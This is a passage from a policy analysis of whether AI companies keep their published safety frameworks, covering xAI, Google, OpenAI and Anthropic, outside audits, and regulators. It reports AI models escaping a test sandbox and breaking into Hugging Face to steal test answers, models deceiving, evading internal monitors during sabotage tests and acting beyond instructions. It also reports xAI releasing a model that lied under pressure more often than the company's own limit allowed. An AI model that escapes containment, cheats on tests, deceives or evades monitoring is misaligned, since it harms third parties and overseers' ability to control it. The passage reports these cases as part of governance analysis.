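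FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the minimum, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. The second use needs less agreement, because a failed test would lead only to more scrutiny. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) cites FAR.AI's standard and combines test results into a Systemic Risk Index for use under the EU code. Neither project has official status, so a developer whose model fails FAR.AI's test may lose customers or reputation but doesn't automatically break any rule.

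## Cases in which a company was accused of breaking its own rules

In the cases below, critics compared a company's conduct with rules that it had published or agreed to. A poor score on an outside test doesn't break those rules unless the company had committed to a better one. The Midas Project, which graded the Seoul signatories in 2025, tracks such cases on a dashboard called Watchtower. The dashboard lists changes to developers' safety policies as well as apparent violations, because a company can avoid a violation by changing the rule first.

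In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's findings into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. More neutral terms would be reading a rule narrowly, breaking it and rewriting it. Only breaking a rule is clearly a failure to comply, because a narrow reading may be correct and the Seoul commitments allow a company to rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons.

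The table gives the description that seems to fit each case best.

| Case | Rule at issue | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Public reporting on new models | Late, but the rule had no deadline |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | No release if the model lies more than half the time on a set test | Broken |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Safeguards against a model that acts on its own against the company | Read narrowly |
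| Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) | New tests after a material gain in performance | Unclear, because Google gave two different answers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (Anthropic, February 2026) | Pause if safeguards fall short | Rewritten |
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, July 2026) | Halt development at the highest risk level | Disputed, because the threshold is vague |

These cases are not a representative sample, so the number of accusations against a company is a poor measure of how it behaves. Most of the accusers are advocacy groups that want stricter regulation and watch a handful of large companies. Nobody can accuse Mistral or DeepSeek of breaking a safety framework, because neither had published one when the Future of Life Institute last checked. Companies that publish long documents also give critics more material, and the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex rests almost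 entirely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule was the easiest to check because it contained a number. At the Seoul deadline in February 2025 the company had only a draft framework, largely made up of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August. Under that version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's ordinary answers with what it asserts under pressure to say something false.

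One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a MASK score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a plain breach, although the defence has some merit. MASK mostly concerns what a model tells people, and programmers seldom ask a coding tool the kinds of question in the benchmark. But a coding agent can also mislead its user, for example by reporting that a program works when it doesn't, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with agents than with chatbots. xAI could also have written an exemption for coding models into the framework, which it had finished only a week earlier, when the model must have been nearly ready.

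California's SB 53 was not yet in force, so the rule was only xAI's own policy. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. A model can therefore pass while lying almost half the time under pressure.

xAI's breach was visible only because its rule was so specific. A company that had promised "appropriate levels of honesty" could have released the same model without anyone being able to show that it had broken its word. If critics punish only the breaches they can prove, companies have a reason to write vaguer rules.

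### Google's late model card and the Deep Think update

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. In the meantime, it described the release as experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

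The letter was fair criticism, because people were using the model for three weeks before they could read about its safety tests. A breach is harder to show. Under the Seoul text, companies should be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, but the text sets no deadline for a model card, and a card can be late even if the tests were done on time.

The following month, OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). Like "experimental", this label placed the release outside normal practice. A safety framework usually applies to a class of models, and the company decides which models belong to that class.

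The second dispute over Google concerned its tests. In its safety framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Longer reasoning, rather than a better model, could explain some of that gap, but the framework's wording covers a material gain from either source.

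The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

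If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept its rule, because the passage commits it to testing but not to publishing the results. But its first answer would then have been incomplete at best, since it implied that the old tests were enough. Outsiders can't tell whether Google kept the rule without knowing what it tested and when.

### OpenAI and the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

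The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about a few words in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of the areas it covers, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches High for cyberattacks, OpenAI must secure it against theft and protect it against misuse before release. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model itself works against the company, for example by deceiving its staff or sabotaging research.

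OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as having High capability for cyberattacks, its first model at that level. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. In one set of tests, which required attacking a simulated network from start to finish, the model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

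OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which included filters and account checks against misuse. Much later in the document, it conceded that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and so would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards required by the company's own framework. Large developers have had to follow their own frameworks under California's SB 53 since January 2026, so the group argued that OpenAI had probably also broken the law. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

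OpenAI said in its defence that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

The framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the entry on cyberattacks, in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had interpreted the rule the same way as the Midas Project, but with the word "probably", so at least one reader had some doubt about the rule before any release depended on it.

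The framework also lists arguments that OpenAI could use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model, and one of them is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have given evidence of low autonomy in a safeguards report, instead of treating low autonomy as a reason not to write one. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also concluded that the language was not ambiguous. OpenAI's reading is possible but seems the weaker of the two.

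The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. But OpenAI described signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the American government's testing centre saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule this out. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it assumed the model lacked it, which removed the requirement for safeguards. A consistently cautious company would have applied the safeguards or changed the framework before the release.

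Whether OpenAI followed its own rules doesn't depend on whether the model caused harm. The model may not have been very dangerous inside OpenAI. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of covert deception, although the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones when testers told it to try.

No authority has publicly ruled on the dispute, and the California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version of the framework.

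### The argument returns after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

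This time the rule at issue was stricter. When a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

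In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had met the threshold. The models had worked through a weekend and combined several zero-days. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also pressed OpenAI for an explanation. OpenAI didn't answer directly and pointed to a review it was carrying out with outside advisers.

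Johnston conceded that the flaws might not have been severe enough to meet the "all severity levels" criterion. That doubt affects only the first way of qualifying. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the attack was new in kind, and the framework doesn't define either term.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), stating that it had assessed Sol as High, not Critical. It didn't discuss the unreleased model separately. On 1 September, it called a later model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not designated the unreleased model Critical either.

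The break-in also weakened OpenAI's position in the earlier dispute. In February, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could not make the same argument about them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI might reply that the rule covers large-scale internal deployment and that this was a test. That would be another narrow reading of the rule, and a risky one, because the model escaped during the test.

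### Anthropic's second document and its dropped promise to pause

Critics in these sources complain that Anthropic changed the commitments in its framework. None of them accuses it of releasing a model in breach of the framework.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which California could not enforce.

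OpenAI took a similar step in May 2026, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond what the law requires.

A company may promise more in a voluntary policy if an honest mistake can't lead to a fine, so having two documents is not necessarily evasion. But the arrangement makes accusations like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex harder to bring under the law. The Midas Project assumed in its legal argument that SB 53 bound OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework. If SB 53 now binds OpenAI only to the newer document, the company could depart from the more detailed Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

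In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause when its safeguards fell short. Anthropic argues in the revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

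Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason for changing it. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under such a rule, finding a model dangerous could seriously harm the company, and the people assessing the model know this. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

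This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's decision about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on one such finding. But Anthropic could also have responded to it by keeping the promise to pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Dropping the promise relieves the pressure on staff but removes much of the reason for having a threshold.

The previous version already had an exception for cases where a rival released a dangerous model, so the change was smaller than it first appears, but version 3.0 removed the whole promise.

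Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy, and it published its reasons. But it had also promised in Seoul to stop if no safeguard was good enough, and its new framework contains no promise to pause. The two are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic intends to honour the Seoul promise separately. Otherwise, it could follow its new rules exactly and still fall short of its earlier promise.

### How other companies weakened their promises to pause

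The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from promises to pause. Readers can easily check its finding about OpenAI against the company's own document.

OpenAI's change came ten months before Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It may do so only if:

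- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors. The last would prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level, but the first depends on OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk. OpenAI kept the instruction to halt at the Critical level, so its written promise is now firmer than Anthropic's.

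Google's and Meta's frameworks also take other companies' conduct into account, but there is less evidence that these two companies weakened an earlier promise than there is for Anthropic. The evidence about Google and Meta comes mainly from the institute's review, while comparing successive versions of Anthropic's policy shows the change directly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that all these statements carry strict conditions. Several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies promised to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

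### When OpenAI held back

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. The main steps, by OpenAI's account, were these:

- 7 August: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements.
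- 18 August: It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold.
- 28 August: It restarted that run.
- 1 September: It designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- 3 September: It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

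The pause had drawbacks for OpenAI, which estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Many of the company's research projects were also still waiting to move to safer systems.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development "as required by" its framework. OpenAI may not have fully met that requirement, because the framework calls for a halt to further development, and OpenAI paused only part of the work and continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, when the new safeguards were in place. In February, however, OpenAI had applied most of the rules for the High level because it could not rule that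 level out.

The 2025 framework also left the safeguards for Critical models to be written later. When Astra arrived, OpenAI wrote the standard, built safeguards to meet it and judged the result within about four weeks. Some of the evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is encouraging. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol.

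OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards, so another assessor might have wanted more time.

The clearest case of restraint came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report with similar findings and added that OpenAI had expected a major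 improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

In this case, a company gave up a product it had planned to sell after its own alignment tests, which is the kind of decision a safety framework is supposed to make possible. The sacrifice was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and by 1 December Gray Swan was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the decision shows that the company did not always put release dates first.

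It is harder to say which rule OpenAI was following. Its April 2025 framework sets no level of deception at which it must cancel a release. The framework lists deception in a category for further research and requires safeguards to hold up against it. OpenAI may therefore have done more than its published rules require, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard next time.

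The public is also much less likely to learn that a company held back a model than that it broke its own rules. After a questionable release, critics can examine the product and usually a model card, but a company that abandons an unannounced model may leave no public trace. OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. OpenAI or other companies may have made similar decisions that remain unknown outside the companies.

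## Outside auditors, regulators and minimum standards

An outsider with access to OpenAI's internal records could find out how many models the company has held back, and why. Similar access would settle some of the disputes over broken promises. Google said it had run additional safety evaluations on the updated Deep Think. If its public documents leave out when, an outsider could check the dates on its test logs to see whether it ran them before the launch.

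OpenAI and its critics disagree about what one passage of its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access could read the drafts and ask the people who wrote them what they meant, but only a court or a regulator would have the legal power to make a ruling that binds the company.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

External evaluators test a model, while auditors examine how the company that built it makes and carries out safety decisions. Suppose that, a week before launch, outside testers find that a new model gives novices real help with a pathogen. Their work may end once they tell the developer. An auditor would also check who read the result, whether it crossed the threshold in the company's framework, who approved the release, and whether the promised filters were running on launch day.

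An audit that checks only procedures could miss that a test plan is too weak to reveal a danger, so a good audit also uses tests of the model.

| Kind of check | Main evidence | What it can show | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Published policies and model cards | Whether the company published what it promised | Whether staff followed the policy |
| External evaluation | The model's behaviour | How easily an attacker gets dangerous help | Whether the company acted on the result |
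| Audit of the company | Internal records, systems and interviews | Whether the tests finished before release, and who approved it | Whether the company's own thresholds are strict enough |
| Regulator's inquiry | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Whether the company broke the law | Conduct that the law doesn't cover |

The most detailed proposal for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit whose launch Fortune (2026) reported in January. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

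Public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some developers give outsiders deeper access, but usually through individual contracts whose terms are seldom public. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how far the auditor relied on the company's word.

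- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about one particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
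- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe the difficulty of ruling out deception as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly give testers a better-protected version of its model than customers receive. An ordinary audit might catch this by comparing the two versions, but a company determined to cheat could probably get past any audit possible today.

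Audits also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a successor was on sale by the end of November, so a yearly report could easily describe a model that few people still use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth, and do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the live product continuously. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire when they no longer held.

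### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence depends on who pays, how much the auditor can see and who controls what gets published. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has rules on all three in its engrossed version, which predates final passage. The table compares these rules with AVERI's proposals.

| Safeguard | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois SB 315 |
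|---|---|---|
| Payment | Disclose all financial relationships and look for alternatives to payment by the audited company | The developer pays, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Choice of auditor | Standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | The developer chooses, from auditors with proven competence |
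| Job moves | Waiting periods between work for developers and work for auditors, in both directions | The report lists the auditor's staff and any conflicts of interest |
| Access | Model internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Publication | Summaries or redacted reports for the public, full reports for the board and in some cases regulators | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

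The Illinois rules on payment leave one large gap. A developer can't pay more for a favourable report, but it hires an auditor every year and may replace one that was too strict, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. If a public body chose the auditor, or developers paid into a common fund, auditors would be less likely to lose a client over a harsh finding.

The Illinois bill gives auditors broad access, although the developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. That seems a fair compromise, since copies of security details could be stolen. The redactions are more worrying. The developer redacts the audit report for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and the state's agencies normally receive the redacted version too, so a regulator may know less about an audit than the company that commissioned it.

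Independence is also hard to find in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists several contributors who have since changed jobs. One now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California Office of Emergency Services. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised 7.5 million dollars, some of it from employees of AI companies. Some people who co-wrote its proposal work for organisations that could carry out the audits it recommends. None of this shows that anyone's judgement is unsound. The waiting periods AVERI wants would keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of auditing for a while, and METR has already had to turn down an evaluation of GPT-5.5 for lack of capacity.

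AVERI hopes that financial incentives will lead companies to get audited even where no law requires it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits for the AI systems they buy, and to settle which AI risks insurance covers. A hospital or an insurer could then ask for an audit report before signing a contract. This would work best for everyday failures that cost customers money. Buyers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

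### Who can act, and what they have done

| Authority | Power | Publicly known action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information, inspect models, fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, with formal investigations reportedly in preparation |
| California attorney general | Seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | No known penalty |
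| New York authorities | Enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Law not yet in effect |
| Illinois authorities | Receive disclosures from January 2027 and audit reports after the duty begins in 2028 | Law not yet in effect |
| White House AI task force | None over the companies' voluntary promises | Deadlines agreed with six companies |

We know of no fine against a developer under any of these rules. The European enforcement powers took effect only four months ago, but SB 53 has been in force for almost a year.

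The two maximum penalties differ greatly. When Gallagher wrote in 2026, Anthropic was reportedly earning close to 20 billion dollars a year. At that rate, a single maximum penalty under SB 53 would equal about 26 minutes of sales, while a fine of 3% would be 600 million dollars. California could penalise several violations at once, but it would have to impose 600 maximum penalties to reach that amount. A company publicly found to have broken a safety law might also lose customers, so the fine isn't the only deterrent.

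A low penalty deters even less when the violation is hard to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in late 2025 that SB 53 gave California no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving it to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on this kind of outside scrutiny, since a campaign group found the evidence in a document OpenAI had published.

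### Europe's first inquiry

The AI Office's first publicly known use of its new powers was to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after two sets of break-ins. OpenAI's were at Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had first given the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

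That step used legal powers that the Future of Life Institute and the OECD lack. The institute can publish the fact that a company skipped its survey, and OECD staff can check that a company has answered every question, but neither can compel a better answer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked, among other things, whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

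*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a formal investigation could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The European Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It also wanted to know whether the models had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

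The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and some lawyers doubt that it does. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption seems a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders could already test it that month, so it was probably on the market, and its developer had a continuing duty to assess its risks. The other model was unreleased. If the exemption protects all testing of unreleased models, the regulator can't act at a stage when a model may be highly capable and its safeguards unfinished.

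### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his stricter earlier bill.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains the result. In the Illinois bill, which follows California's law closely, an event qualifies in one of four ways:

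1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

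Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the break-in, so only the last route could apply. But OpenAI could argue that the models were attacking a target, not deceiving the company. The Illinois law therefore probably wouldn't have covered the event either.

This is a serious weakness in laws meant to produce early evidence. A model's escape can reveal a fault that would matter greatly next time, even if nobody is injured. *Trust but Verify* is sympathetic to California's approach, but it too concludes that the state must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

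### What Brussels receives in private

Companies that signed the EU code give the AI Office confidential frameworks and model reports, from which it can learn much more than the public can from the published summaries. The office can also ask follow-up questions. But the European Commission only publishes a list of the signatories and doesn't say whether each one follows the code. Readers can't tell whether the office has accepted a company's report, sent it back or not yet read it.

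Signatories also belong to a taskforce that the AI Office chairs to help companies apply the code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor may already have released an unsafe one. The AI Office told them companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

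This guidance matters because the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make some allowance for what competitors do. The public still doesn't know whether the office considers either company's wording acceptable. Meta, whose threshold also depends on what rivals offer, did not sign the code and so isn't a signatory member of the taskforce.

Some of this secrecy is necessary because a full report might explain how to defeat a safeguard. Publishing only the AI Office's verdict would reveal much less. The office could publish the date of each company's last report, the parts of the code it found satisfactory and the number of corrections it requested, without releasing any test results.

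### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list:

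- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a plan for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates come a year before the audits in Illinois begin, and they apply to companies that have never had to hire a safety auditor. xAI and Meta may have the most work to do. But a company meets the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The dates also don't determine what the auditor may see or publish.

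The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mislead, because each company puts its own standards in place and there may be six different minimums. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for those standards. An auditor could advise on the standards during that month, but would then be checking rules it had helped write.

Whether the accord will gain legal force is unclear. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. But Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks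 or independent checks. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding such requirements, the Illinois audits would disappear and the accord would be the main American replacement.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging "patchwork", which gives companies some reason to want a single federal rule. Under the Illinois bill, a developer may comply by following a state-approved federal law or guidance document, provided that it requires equally strict audits and incident reports. A voluntary accord would not qualify because it would not require either.

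### Whether the law should set a minimum

An audit is only as demanding as the rules the auditor applies. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it complied, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same point about SB 53 with an extreme example. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and an honest auditor would have to confirm that the company was doing what it wrote.

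This objection is strong against vague rules but weaker against precise ones. In August 2025, an auditor could have told xAI's board, perhaps before the release, that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the company's own limit on lying. The Illinois bill also calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls and a description of any material deviations from the law's requirements. Even if a company's framework was thin, an auditor could expose that nobody had the authority to stop a launch. But under the Illinois rules, the auditor could not fail a company because its threshold was too high.

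Gallagher proposes that companies no longer write the standards themselves. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit, writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a variant for AI, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for achieving them. Competition could produce better tests than a ministry would, but companies might favour the least demanding body, so the government would have to withdraw licences from lax ones.

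In AVERI's proposal, Brundage and colleagues borrow a different institution from accounting, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. It would deal with careless or overly accommodating auditors but would not by itself give developers stricter safety rules, so a country that wanted both would also need the standard-setter.

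Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argues that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. He says the technology changes too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. *Trust but Verify*, whose advisory group included Ball, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules while government bodies check what companies claim.

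The disagreement with Ball is over who should write the rules that auditors apply, and how soon, rather than over audits themselves. He co-authored AVERI's proposal, although, according to the paper, co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

Experience so far supports part of Ball's argument. Test suites that looked difficult have become useless within months, and Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for much more familiar kinds of AI. A 2024 law that named a particular test and passing score would already look outdated. But letting companies set their own thresholds has also had time to work. They promised to do so in Seoul, and more than two years later most of those thresholds are still too vague for an outsider to apply.

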